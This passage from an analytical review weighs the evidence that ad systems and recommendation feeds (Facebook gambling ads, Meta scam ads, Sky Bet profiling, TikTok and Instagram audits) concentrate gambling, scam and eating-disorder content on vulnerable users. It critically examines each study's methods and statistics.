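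(4.52 × 1.3% + 1.66 × 0.2%) / (4.52 + 1.66) ≈ 1.0%

In an audience with equal numbers of men and women, 0.75% would be high-risk gamblers. The gender skew alone would raise that share by about a third, even if the system did not respond to signs of a gambling problem. The exposure is unequal either way, but a regulator trying to reduce it would need to know whether the system was responding to gender or to the gambling itself.

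The numbers are also somewhat imprecise. Two people copied the figures from the library by hand and disagreed often enough that the first author rechecked the whole dataset against screenshots. Five ads, three from Betfair and two from BetVictor, account for a fifth of the total reach, so a few campaigns could have a large effect on the ratio. The most widely seen ad, which reached 1.32 million accounts, described Betfair's tools for safer gambling and showed footage of slots and other gambling.

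In the sample, 78% of the ads were not restricted to men. Petrovskaya said in the press release that few ads targeted men directly and that ads open to everyone still reached young men. That description fits the data better than Petrovskaya and colleagues' conclusion that the ads show an industry "actively aiming to recruit male gamblers", though the conclusion may be true of the men-only ads.

### Gambling ads and unemployment in Australia

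In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) studied income, education and work as well as gender. Their data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers use a browser plugin to donate the Facebook ads they see. The sample contains 435,314 ad views by 891 people between 2021 and 2023. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the ads by subject. Human reviewers checked its subject labels for 100 ads and accepted 97% of them.

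Of the volunteers who were looking for work, 37% saw at least one gambling ad, compared with 18% of full-time workers. But the two groups may also differ in age, gender or schooling, so the researchers used a regression to separate these influences:

log(expected gambling ads) = log(all ads seen) + baseline + effects of gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference

The comparison accounts for the total number of ads each person saw, so people don't score higher simply because they spend more time on Facebook. The results are rate ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that gambling ads made up twice as large a share of one group's ads as of the reference group's, with the other listed traits held equal.

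| Group | Reference group | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, looking for work | Full-time workers | 2.89 | 1.32–6.33 |
| Did not finish school | People with a bachelor's degree | 2.48 | 1.28–4.80 |
| Men | Women | 2.25 | 1.63–3.10 |
| Income A$104,000–155,999 | A$156,000 or more | 2.19 | 1.20–4.02 |
| Unemployed, not looking for work | Full-time workers | 2.02 | 1.02–3.97 |
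| Income A$20,800–25,999 | A$156,000 or more | 2.02 | 1.03–3.94 |

Chen and colleagues describe this as heightened targeting of socioeconomically vulnerable people. The results for work and schooling are consistent with this, but the confidence intervals are wide because only 34 people in the sample were looking for work and only 45 hadn't finished school.

The income results don't support the description. The second-highest income band had a higher ratio than any of the low-income bands, and six of the eleven bands below the top one, including the two lowest, didn't differ significantly from the top. The main pattern is that the highest earners, especially women, saw few gambling ads. When the researchers let the gender gap vary with income, men in the top band saw gambling ads at nearly 17 times the rate of women in that band, compared with 3.7 times among people earning about A$41,600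 to A$52,000. The 77 people in the top band are therefore an unusual baseline for the other bands.

The paper attributes the disparities to "algorithmic biases", but the regression doesn't control for how advertisers chose their audiences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separating advertisers' intentions from the platform's influence is a key difficulty for such studies. A bookmaker could produce the same ratios by uploading its customer list if many of its customers were out of work. The ratios could also arise if unemployed people had clicked on betting ads more often, perhaps because they had more free time or hoped to win money.

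Two of the paper's other results suggest that ad prices may partly explain the difference in gambling ads. People looking for work also saw political ads at 1.84 times the rate of full-time workers, and education and career ads at 1.49 times the rate. Their interests could easily explain the career ads, but less obviously the political ones. If shops and car makers bid less for people without a wage, gambling and several other kinds of ads would fill a larger share of those people's feeds. The ratio for gambling was the largest of the three, which might reflect a more specific cause, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

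The volunteers were also an unusual group. About three quarters had a university degree, and 72% supported the Labor or Green parties.

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues gave language models descriptions of the ads a person had seen and asked them to infer the person's gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference. The models did better than guesses based on Australian census data and matched or exceeded human judges. When they got age or income wrong, they often chose a neighbouring bracket, and they did better with longer sequences of ads.

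The researchers are mainly concerned about privacy, since a browser extension that can read ads could profile its users without their knowledge. The result also shows that the ads a person sees depend on such traits or on things closely related to them, but not whether advertisers or Facebook cause this. The researchers didn't use the models to infer gambling problems or any other health condition, so it is unknown whether those can also be inferred from ads.

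### People trying to cut down

Unlike these studies, an Australian study began with people who had experienced harm from alcohol or gambling or were at risk of it (ADM+S Centre, *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians*, 2024). Participants collected the ads on their phones using a mobile version of the Ad Observatory's tools. They also shared two lists from their Facebook accounts: the interests Facebook had assigned to them and the advertisers that had targeted them. In interviews, they discussed what they had found with researchers.

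Facebook had labelled people who were trying to drink or gamble less as interested in alcohol or gambling. Alcohol and gambling companies had also uploaded data about these people. Participants said the ads were nearly impossible to escape. One of them, Oliver, said alcohol ads followed him even when he browsed second-hand goods on Facebook Marketplace.

The study is valuable because it describes the experience of people who want to stop drinking or gambling, which isn't visible in counts of men and unemployed people. But the centre's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with people who drink or gamble without problems, so it doesn't show that people at risk saw more of these ads than other customers did. One of the study's funders, the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education, also campaigns for limits on this kind of marketing.

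The uploaded data are evidence against a purely emergent explanation, because the companies chose to send Facebook information about these people. They may have selected their heaviest customers, or they may have uploaded all their customers, which would also have put people with a problem on the list. The announcement's title says that companies target ads at the Australians "most at risk of harm". The findings support this only in the sense that the people targeted include those at risk, not in the sense that companies target them because of the risk.

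The interest labels are closer to emergent targeting. Someone who has recently decided to stop gambling may have bet for years, and a system that learns from past behaviour will keep treating gambling as one of their interests.

### Meta's documents on scam ads

According to internal Meta documents described in a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 6 November 2025), people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's ad system tries to match ads to users' interests.

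This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from inside Meta and concerns the ad delivery system. Staff estimated in December 2024 that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Annual revenue from such ads was about $7 billion, according to another document. If clicking on one scam ad makes a user more likely to be shown others, people who respond to fraud will see a growing share of it, even if the scammers never ask to target people who are easy to deceive.

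In the documents, the system responds to clicks, which are only a rough sign of vulnerability. Many people who click on a fake investment offer recognise it as a scam and leave, and others may click because they are interested in investing. Scammers could add to the effect by uploading the details of people who have responded before, though the documents' explanation doesn't depend on that.

The defence that this is interest matching is weaker for scams than for betting. A football fan can enjoy a bet and know what it costs. Someone who responds to a scam is interested in something that doesn't exist, such as a guaranteed return, so showing them more scam ads never gives them what they wanted. Whether this amounts to exploitation depends on what happens to people after they see the extra ads. Meta earns money from the ads, but the documents, as Horwitz reports them, don't include figures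 on how much those people lost.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers a penalty to win ad auctions. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in ad revenue.

A penalty of this kind can reduce the number of scam ads while concentrating the rest on the people most likely to respond. In a made-up example, a fake investment scheme bids $10 for each new contact and competes with an ordinary ad worth two cents. A wary user has a 1 in 400 chance of responding and a trusting user has a 1 in 50 chance, so the scam ad is worth 2.5 cents for the first and 20 cents for the second, and it wins both auctions. If the penalty makes the scammer's bid count for half as much, those values fall to 1.25 cents and 10 cents, and the scam ad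 wins only the auction for the trusting user. Meta then shows half as many scam ads, but all of them go to the trusting user. Horwitz reports no breakdown of who continued to see scam ads, so it isn't known whether this happened.

Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view that distorted Meta's approach. He called one estimate, that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but didn't provide it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. These statements don't address whether people who click on scam ads are shown more of them, because Meta could have reduced the total number of scam ads and still shown most of the remaining ones to the same people.

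The scammers chose to deceive people, but nobody at Meta had to decide to show more scam ads to the most responsive users. Once staff had written the pattern down, Meta could no longer call it an unknown side effect. This is therefore one of the borderline cases, where a pattern emerged from training and the company then knew about it.

### Deliberate profiling at Sky Bet

A bookmaker can also deliberately profile its own customers. In England, a man known in court as RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming (Sky Bet), an online betting and casino business. The case covered about two years ending in early 2019, when he had overcome a gambling problem. According to the judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, published by the National Archives, he claimed that Sky Bet had tracked him with cookies, built a detailed profile of him and used it to send marketing that fed his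 compulsive gambling.

Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports evidence from the case that Sky Bet held around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer at any time and also received data from outside firms. The company used the data to sort customers for marketing campaigns and to build "propensity models", which predict what customers will do next. One model estimated how likely customers who bet on sport outside matches were to also bet during them.

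The Sky Bet case differs from the Facebook studies because no separate platform chose among eligible users. Sky Bet collected the data, built the models and sent the marketing, so the profiling was deliberate. But the model that Decision Marketing describes predicted betting during matches. If compulsive gamblers bet during matches more often than others, such a model would rank them highly, and the company could concentrate its marketing on them without ever specifying problem gamblers.

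The main issue in the court case was whether RTM had consented. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account in April 2017. Sky Bet began sending him marketing that July, after its records showed a change in his preferences, though he didn't remember opting in. In April 2018, according to the company's records, he ticked boxes to accept new terms and a new privacy notice, and chose to keep his marketing preferences as they were.

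In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled in RTM's favour. She accepted that his actions had indicated consent, but found that he had clicked through without thinking and that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. His consent was therefore invalid, which she held made all the disputed cookies, data processing and marketing unlawful. She also found that his responses to the marketing were closely linked to his gambling problem. A model trained on those responses would have learned from his compulsion, regardless of what he wanted.

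The judge recognised that a company can't examine every customer's state of mind. She thought Sky Bet's 2018 consent process would work for most people, but that a few would always click without choosing freely, and that the company bore the legal risk of marketing to them. Patrick Rennie, a lawyer for Sky Bet, objected in SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) that this left companies close to strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

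On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. It held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the court considered the particular customer's vulnerability irrelevant to this test.

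The court also held that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem has no bearing on whether the customer gave consent. Sky Bet and the UK's data protection regulator had both accepted that the problem might matter if the company knew or should have known about it, but the court disagreed. SBC News incorrectly summarises the ruling as finding that Sky Bet could not have known about the effect of RTM's gambling problem.

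The Court of Appeal also held that the judge wasn't entitled to find that Sky Bet had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and that she was wrong to treat its profiling of him for marketing as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court without declaring the profiling lawful, and asked both sides for submissions on which issues that court should decide.

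## Test accounts: how feeds respond to signs of distress or disordered eating

Real users have years of logged behaviour, so records of what they saw rarely show why a platform chose it for them. Researchers can avoid this problem with test accounts, also called sock puppets, which they open and run, often with software, to imitate a type of person.

In a typical audit, researchers register several new accounts with a chosen age and country. They give each account a rule, such as watching dieting videos to the end and skipping everything else, then run the accounts at the same time and record every post that appears. If two groups of accounts differ only in the rule, any difference between their feeds must come from the platform's response to their behavior or from chance.

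Chance strongly affects what a test account is shown. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two automated accounts side by side with identical settings and behaviour. The hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with about 20% for videos within one account's feed. In an audit with one account per group, researchers can easily mistake a chance difference for an effect.

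### How quickly a feed adapts

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how long TikTok takes to detect an account's interest. They assigned accounts an interest in video games, food or both, with at least a dozen accounts in each group. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the account's assigned interest. If they matched, the account watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator.

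The feed began showing many more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts and 52% of those shown to the food accounts matched their interest.

The accounts interested in both gaming and food responded to the two subjects in the same way, but the researchers estimate that their feeds settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food. TikTok may have more gaming videos, or other users may watch them for longer. The same could be true of dieting videos, so a feed that quickly fills with them isn't necessarily responding to anything unusual about the account.

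Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer changed the feed more than liking videos or following creators did. This matters for people in distress, who may linger on a video without wanting more like it. However, the study probably underestimated the effect of likes and follows. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows made through its website were missing, so the recommender may never have received them.

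### Searching for help, then watching

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes people who express distress from people who ask for help. They ran 30 new accounts for the first seven days of January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and a similar phrase, while the other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Every account watched 14 of the resulting videos for 10 to 15 seconds each, then scrolled through about 40 videos a day in TikTok's For You feed without searching again.

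Each half had five accounts following each of three viewing rules. Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped other videos. Avoidant accounts did the reverse, and passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds. No account liked or followed anything. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified videos as being about mental health or not, and later labelled some of the mental health videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful.

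| Viewing rule | First search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The viewing rule made far more difference than the search. Mental health content made up about 45% of what engaged accounts received, whether they had typed a confession of loneliness or a request for help. Baumann and colleagues' gaming and food accounts received a larger share of matching videos, but they also sent stronger signals. Nothing in the two studies suggests that TikTok promotes sad videos more than videos about games. The results look like interest matching, which is consistent with the European Commission's preliminary finding that the feed recommends more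 of whatever a user interacts with.

Asking for help had a partial benefit in Jamie and colleagues' results. Accounts that had searched for help received between a quarter and a third fewer potentially harmful videos than accounts with the same viewing rule that had expressed distress. Among the engaged accounts, those that had searched for help also received more supportive videos. The feeds may have been responding to the words of the search or to the 14 videos that the accounts watched straight afterwards, which also differed between the two groups. Jamie and colleagues still conclude that asking for help doesn't protect users, because potentially harmful videos continued to appear in every group.

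The broad label "potentially harmful" covers videos about suicide and self-harm, but its largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning cheerful advice that dismisses real distress. The paper also reports that about 42% of the For You videos shown to engaged accounts were potentially harmful. That figure is inconsistent with the table, because the For You feed supplied about 40 of the 42 videos in an average session.

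The classifier was only moderately accurate. A person checked its labels for 100 videos, and the researchers measured the agreement with an F1 score, which falls when the classifier flags the wrong videos or misses the right ones. Out of a possible 100%, it scored 77% for mental health, 65% for potentially harmful content and 64% for potentially supportive content. It found every mental health video in the sample, but only 63% of the videos it flagged as mental health content were about mental health.

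The researchers point out that such errors should affect all the groups similarly, so the large gap between engaged and avoidant accounts is probably real. The errors matter more for their claim that avoidance never quite removes the content. The classifier flagged 25.2% of all videos. If 63% of those flags were right, then 15.9% of all videos were about mental health and the classifier wrongly flagged another 9.3%. The share of ordinary videos that it flagged by mistake would be:

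9.3 / (100 − 15.9) ≈ 11%

At that rate, an account that saw no mental health videos would appear to see 11%, about what the avoidant accounts recorded. The mental health content that seemed to persist in their feeds may therefore have been mostly misclassification, though the estimate is rough because it rests on 100 videos.

Jamie and colleagues also suggest that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. But all 30 accounts searched for mental health on the first day, so the study had no accounts without that search for comparison.

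### A username that mentions weight loss

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried in *Deadly by Design* (2022) to vary a sign of vulnerability while keeping the accounts' behaviour the same. It opened eight TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, two in each of four English-speaking countries. One account in each pair had a random female name, and the other had a username containing "loseweight". The researchers chose this signal because earlier work had found that Instagram users in communities that promote eating disorders often put related words in their usernames.

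The researchers scrolled through each feed for 30 minutes. When a video was about body image, mental health, eating disorders or self-harm, they watched it for ten seconds and liked it. They skipped all other videos.

| Subject | Four standard accounts | Four "loseweight" accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image, including weight loss | 87 | 17 |

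In the introduction, the centre's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, cited the twelvefold difference in self-harm videos as evidence that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it". But a feed that reacted to the word "loseweight" should have shown more weight-loss videos. Those videos fall under body image, and the "loseweight" accounts saw only a fifth as many videos in that category as the standard accounts did. They saw only six more videos about eating disorders than the standard accounts.

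The researchers' likes are a more likely explanation. An account might by chance get a few videos about depression early on. The researchers like them, so the feed shows more, and some of those mention self-harm. The timing fits this explanation, since mental health videos rose from 6% of what the "loseweight" accounts saw in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. With four accounts in each group, one or two that happened to get such videos early could produce most of the difference between the groups.

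TikTok disputed the findings, saying that the researchers hadn't used the app as typical people do and that an account's name shouldn't affect what it is shown. The first objection applies to nearly all test accounts. Researchers could test the second with many more pairs of accounts that scroll at a fixed speed and like nothing, so that only their usernames differ.

The centre counted all videos about eating disorders and self-harm as harmful, including those about recovery, because it often couldn't tell what a video was meant to do. The count therefore overstates how many videos encouraged self-harm or eating disorders, although the centre argues that recovery videos can also distress people.

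The group has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Its December 2026 investigation, *The Looks Trap*, examined "looksmaxxing", which means trying to become more attractive, sometimes by dangerous means. According to *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers ran six TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and recorded 6,781 posts over two hours of scrolling. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and building muscle.

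*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that test accounts received 19 times as many recommendations for suicide and self-harm content after researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. The increase could reflect the accounts' changed behaviour or the longer time they had spent scrolling. Telling these apart would require a second set of accounts that kept scrolling without changing their behaviour.

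Amnesty International reports a similar pattern in France, where teenage test accounts that engaged with mental health content saw videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours. Such results are good evidence that a child can reach dangerous material quickly. Estimating how much the earlier viewing contributed requires a comparison with what accounts that had shown no interest in mental health saw in the same hours.

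### One video on YouTube, one follow on Instagram

Some recommendations don't depend on a profile of the user. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), researchers registered an American account as a 13-year-old girl and opened videos found with popular eating disorder search terms. They recorded the ten suggestions in the "Up Next" panel beside each video and did this 100 times, clearing the account's history and cookies each time.

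The researchers judged 344 of the 1,000 suggestions to be harmful eating disorder content that broke YouTube's rules. Another 294 were about eating disorders or weight loss, and 50 of the 1,000 involved self-harm or suicide.

Because the researchers had erased the history, YouTube could not have learned anything about the girl over time and had little information beyond the current video and her stated age. The panel showed videos that resembled the one on the screen, much as it might for a guitar lesson. The audit also can't show whether her age made a difference, because it had no parallel adult account.

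The results still count against YouTube's safeguards. The company's policies ban videos that promote eating disorders and restrict some others to adults. For American teenagers, it says it also limits repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights. Yet when the researchers reported 100 harmful videos, YouTube left 81 of them up without an age restriction or label.

A 2026 repeat of the test found that harmful suggestions had fallen from one in three to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). For a British profile, Citi Newsroom reports a fall from one in four to one in ten. The centre takes this as a sign that regulation works. But Citi Newsroom also reports similar results for American profiles, and the United States has neither the European nor the British law in question. YouTube may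 have changed its system everywhere because of those laws, or the system may have improved for other reasons.

The accounts' interest was much more obvious on Instagram. For *'Thinstagram'*, which the Tech Transparency Project published with the campaign group Reset in December 2021, researchers created one account for a 29-year-old and another for a 14-year-old. The researchers posted pictures of thin bodies, used the vocabulary of eating disorder communities in the accounts' profiles and followed accounts that promoted extreme thinness.

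After a test account followed just one such account, Instagram began to recommend others, some of which openly promoted anorexia. It did this for the 14-year-old too, despite its policy of removing content that encourages eating disorders. The test had no comparison account. One would also expect these recommendations from any system that suggests accounts similar to those a user follows. The test therefore shows a failure of moderation more clearly than it shows emergent targeting.

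It also revealed a danger that counting recommended videos does not measure. Within four days, a self-described anorexia "coach" contacted the adult account and tried to move the conversation to another app. The account's following also grew more than sevenfold in the three weeks after the researchers stopped using it. They take this as a sign that Instagram was recommending the account to others. If so, a recommender can harm vulnerable people by making them easy to find, even if it shows them nothing dangerous.

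### Changing only the stated age or the phone

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, compared TikTok accounts that behaved the same way but stated different ages. In December 2025 they ran pairs of German accounts for an hour a day over ten days. In each pair, one account's stated age was 16 or 17 and the other's was 20 or 21, and both had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify.

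A vision-language model found advertising in 1,346 of the 7,095 videos. Some were formal ads, which companies pay TikTok to show. The rest were promotional videos, in which a brand or an influencer advertises something without paying TikTok. Most of these carried no label. The researchers measured targeting as follows:

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share on that topic among ads shown to same-age accounts with other interests

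Beauty was the topic of 92% of the promotional videos that the 16-year-old interested in beauty saw, compared with 6% for the other two minors. The difference, her profiling effect, was 86 percentage points.

| Interest | Minor, promotional videos | Adult, promotional videos | Adult, formal ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 86 | 60 | 16 (not significant) |
| Fitness | 84 | 67 | 10 |
| Gaming | 93 | 87 | 14 |

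Formal ads were different. The three minors saw only 28 of them, compared with 515 for the adults, and Solarova and colleagues found no consistent sign that TikTok had matched them to the minors' interests. EU law forbids showing minors ads based on profiling, and TikTok apparently follows this rule where it applies.

The paper's main comparison, which found targeting of minors five to eight times stronger than in formal advertising to adults, is between different kinds of ad. For promotional videos alone, targeting was nearly as strong for adults as for minors. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos on their topic, so TikTok filled their feeds with that topic, and most of the promotional videos they saw were bound to match it. The data show that TikTok also matches commercial videos to minors' interests, but not that it seeks out minors because they are easier to persuade.

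There was only one pair of accounts for each interest, so the remaining gaps between the minor and adult accounts could be due to chance. The paired accounts' viewing also diverged. In ten hours each, the adult fitness account watched 2,341 videos and the minor account only 876, partly because the adult account's videos were much shorter.

Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *From Scroll to Sale*, using phone price as a stand-in for income. They ran 24 TikTok accounts on three phone models costing $80, $499 and $924. The accounts were split equally between ages 26 and 46 and between male and female names, and all liked, commented and shared at the same rates.

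Ads made up 33.9% of videos on the cheapest phone, 31.5% on the mid-priced one and 29.1% on the most expensive. In a regression that adjusted for age, gender and the number of videos watched, the cheapest and most expensive phones differed by about 80 ads per account. If price had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in nine. Among ads that mentioned a discount, the median discount was 45% on the cheapest phone and 20% on the most expensive.

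This is at most a hint that TikTok treats poorer users differently. TikTok lets advertisers target users by device price, so shops may have deliberately aimed their biggest discounts at people with cheap phones. The phones also differed in age and brand. The researchers didn't measure whether the cheaper phones received more ads for loans or gambling.

In a separate part of the study, 32 accounts used the same phone model but interacted with videos differently. Ads made up 25.7% of videos for accounts that only scrolled, 30.8% for those that liked some videos and 35.2% for those that shared some. Behaviour therefore affected the share of ads more clearly than the price of the phone did.

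### Results that are hard to repeat

Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine months of working time to repeat several earlier TikTok audits, including one from three and a half years before. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to another's code was broken. TikTok's website changed several times while they worked. The company banned 5 of their accounts towards the end of their audit and another 15 afterwards.

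Some older findings no longer held. Earlier audits had found a 35% overlap between the feeds of identical accounts, rather than 10%, and had ranked following a creator as the strongest signal, ahead of watching. The results also depended, sometimes completely, on how similarity was measured. For accounts in different countries, a strict count of shared hashtags gave almost no similarity between feeds, while a looser count gave about 65%.

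The audits that were repeated dealt with personalisation in general, not mental health or eating disorders. Still, the campaign groups' audits use the same method with fewer accounts, and there is no reason to expect their exact figures to hold for longer. A 2022 finding about self-harm videos on TikTok describes a system that the company has since changed and posts that users have mostly stopped watching.

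The missing likes may also affect later work. Solarova and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the reproducibility study, ran their accounts through TikTok's website. If the site was still dropping likes in December 2025, TikTok would have inferred the accounts' interests mainly from viewing time. The matching they found would still stand, but the explanation for it would change.

### What a script leaves out

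Test accounts can show that a feed responds to long pauses on sad videos. But a depressed teenager, a trainee counsellor and a test account could all leave the same log of pauses. Whether the feed picks out depressed people by responding to pauses depends on how often they pause on such videos compared with everyone else, which only data from real users can show. Test accounts also can't be harmed, so this kind of audit can't establish exploitation.

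Scripts are also more consistent than people. The engaged accounts in Jamie and colleagues' audit watched every video that the classifier flagged and skipped nearly everything else for a week. Someone with depression would also watch football and recipes, which might slow the feed's response. But real people produce signals that the scripts don't imitate, such as what they write to friends or how their habits change during a bad month. If a platform's system recognised vulnerable users from those signals, it would never respond to a test account that way, so an audit that finds no targeting wouldn't rule it out.

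The most informative comparisons hold viewing behaviour constant and change only a sign of vulnerability. The cleanest example so far varies stated age. The username test had the same design but used too few accounts.

Researchers could apply the same design to the gambler and the football fan. Two large groups of accounts would watch the same betting videos for the same number of seconds, one in the early evening and the other in the middle of the night. If the night-time accounts then received more betting videos, the feed would be responding to something beyond an interest in betting. Late-night viewing would be a proxy for a gambling problem only if people with one are more likely than other bettors to scroll at that hour.

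## Records of real users: eating disorders, body image and self-harm

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes an internal study in which Meta used its own records to compare what teenagers saw on Instagram, depending on whether they felt bad about their bodies after using it. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt this way. They then examined by hand a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months.

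The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent content", meaning posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or involved disordered eating or a negative body image. Instagram's rules allow such posts. The researchers also counted several other kinds of sensitive content.

| Share of posts seen | 223 teens who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teens |
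|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the sample and, if both groups saw the same number of posts per person, received 43% of the eating disorder adjacent posts.

The second row makes the first harder to interpret. If the feed responded only to worries about body image, that would not obviously explain why it showed the same teenagers twice as much risky behaviour and cruelty. They may have had other troubles, or a general taste for intense content. They may also have differed from the other teenagers in age or gender, and the story mentions no adjustment for either.

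Meta's researchers wrote that it "is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings" and noted that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be looking for such posts. Their survey also asked how people felt after using Instagram. A teenager with no earlier worries whose feed was full of models might have answered "often", so the researchers were partly grouping people by their reaction to the feed.

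Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. Radesky thought it supported the idea that Instagram is profiling psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeding them more harmful content, since much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. That is a fair reason to doubt that searches explain the whole gap, but a feed also contains posts from accounts a teenager chose to follow, and the published figures don't separate these from recommendations.

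Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

According to the document, Meta's screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had only recently begun to build a tool to detect such content. If Instagram's ranking did concentrate these posts on unhappy teenagers, it probably learned to do so from users' behaviour rather than from a rule somebody specified, because the company had no reliable label for the posts.

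### TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders

In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, with 49 healthy people. They used data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records, to study 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered to the participants over one month.

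The essay *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the study's main results, which are estimates from statistical models:

| Type of video | Increase for people with eating disorders | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 times as many |
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 times as many |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 times as many |
| "Toxic" eating disorder videos, similar to pro-anorexia material | +4,343% | 44 times as many |

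The last figure is so large partly because healthy people see almost none of these videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same participants as in the earlier study. TikTok delivered an average of 5,871 videos to each person, 39 of which had hashtags promoting eating disorders. If the 44-fold ratio applies to these counts, a healthy person who watched as much TikTok would have seen about one. This estimate is rough because the newer study used a better method to find misspelled hashtags.

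Exposure also varied widely between patients. Videos promoting eating disorders made up 1.2% of a patient's feed on average, but the median was 0.3%, and one patient's share was 20%. Without that patient, the average would be about 0.7%. So a typical patient's feed contained few of these videos. The gap in dieting videos is smaller as a multiple, but may matter more in everyday use if those videos are much more common.

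*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), reports that people with eating disorders were much more likely than others to be shown dieting videos but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, so likes don't explain the difference. Heavier use doesn't explain it either, because the two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, although people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop.

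The review suggests that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time. A made-up example shows how a small difference in watching could grow into a large one in delivery. Suppose that a feed gives each subject a share in proportion to the time a user has just spent on it, and that dieting videos start at 1%. Someone who watches dieting videos for as long as any others stays at 1%. Someone who watches them for one and a half times as long multiplies their odds by 1.5 in every round:

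1% → 1.5% → 2.2% → 3.3% → 4.9%

After four rounds, the second person sees nearly five times as many dieting videos, without having liked any of them. Real feeds don't follow a rule this simple, because a single subject would eventually take over. The example shows only that a slight difference in engagement is compatible with a large gap in exposure. The likes also leave out searches and follows, which people with eating disorders may have used to ask for some of this content.

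The studies have conflicting results on whether patients who see more of these videos are more ill. In the 2024 comparison, a stronger tilt towards the four types of video was associated with more severe symptoms. In the 2026 study, the number of videos promoting eating disorders had practically no correlation with symptom severity (−0.01). But with 42 people, that study had only a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The 2024 result may be partly due to the inclusion of a healthy group, who by definition had milder symptoms and also saw fewer of the videos.

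### Recovery videos and harmful ones

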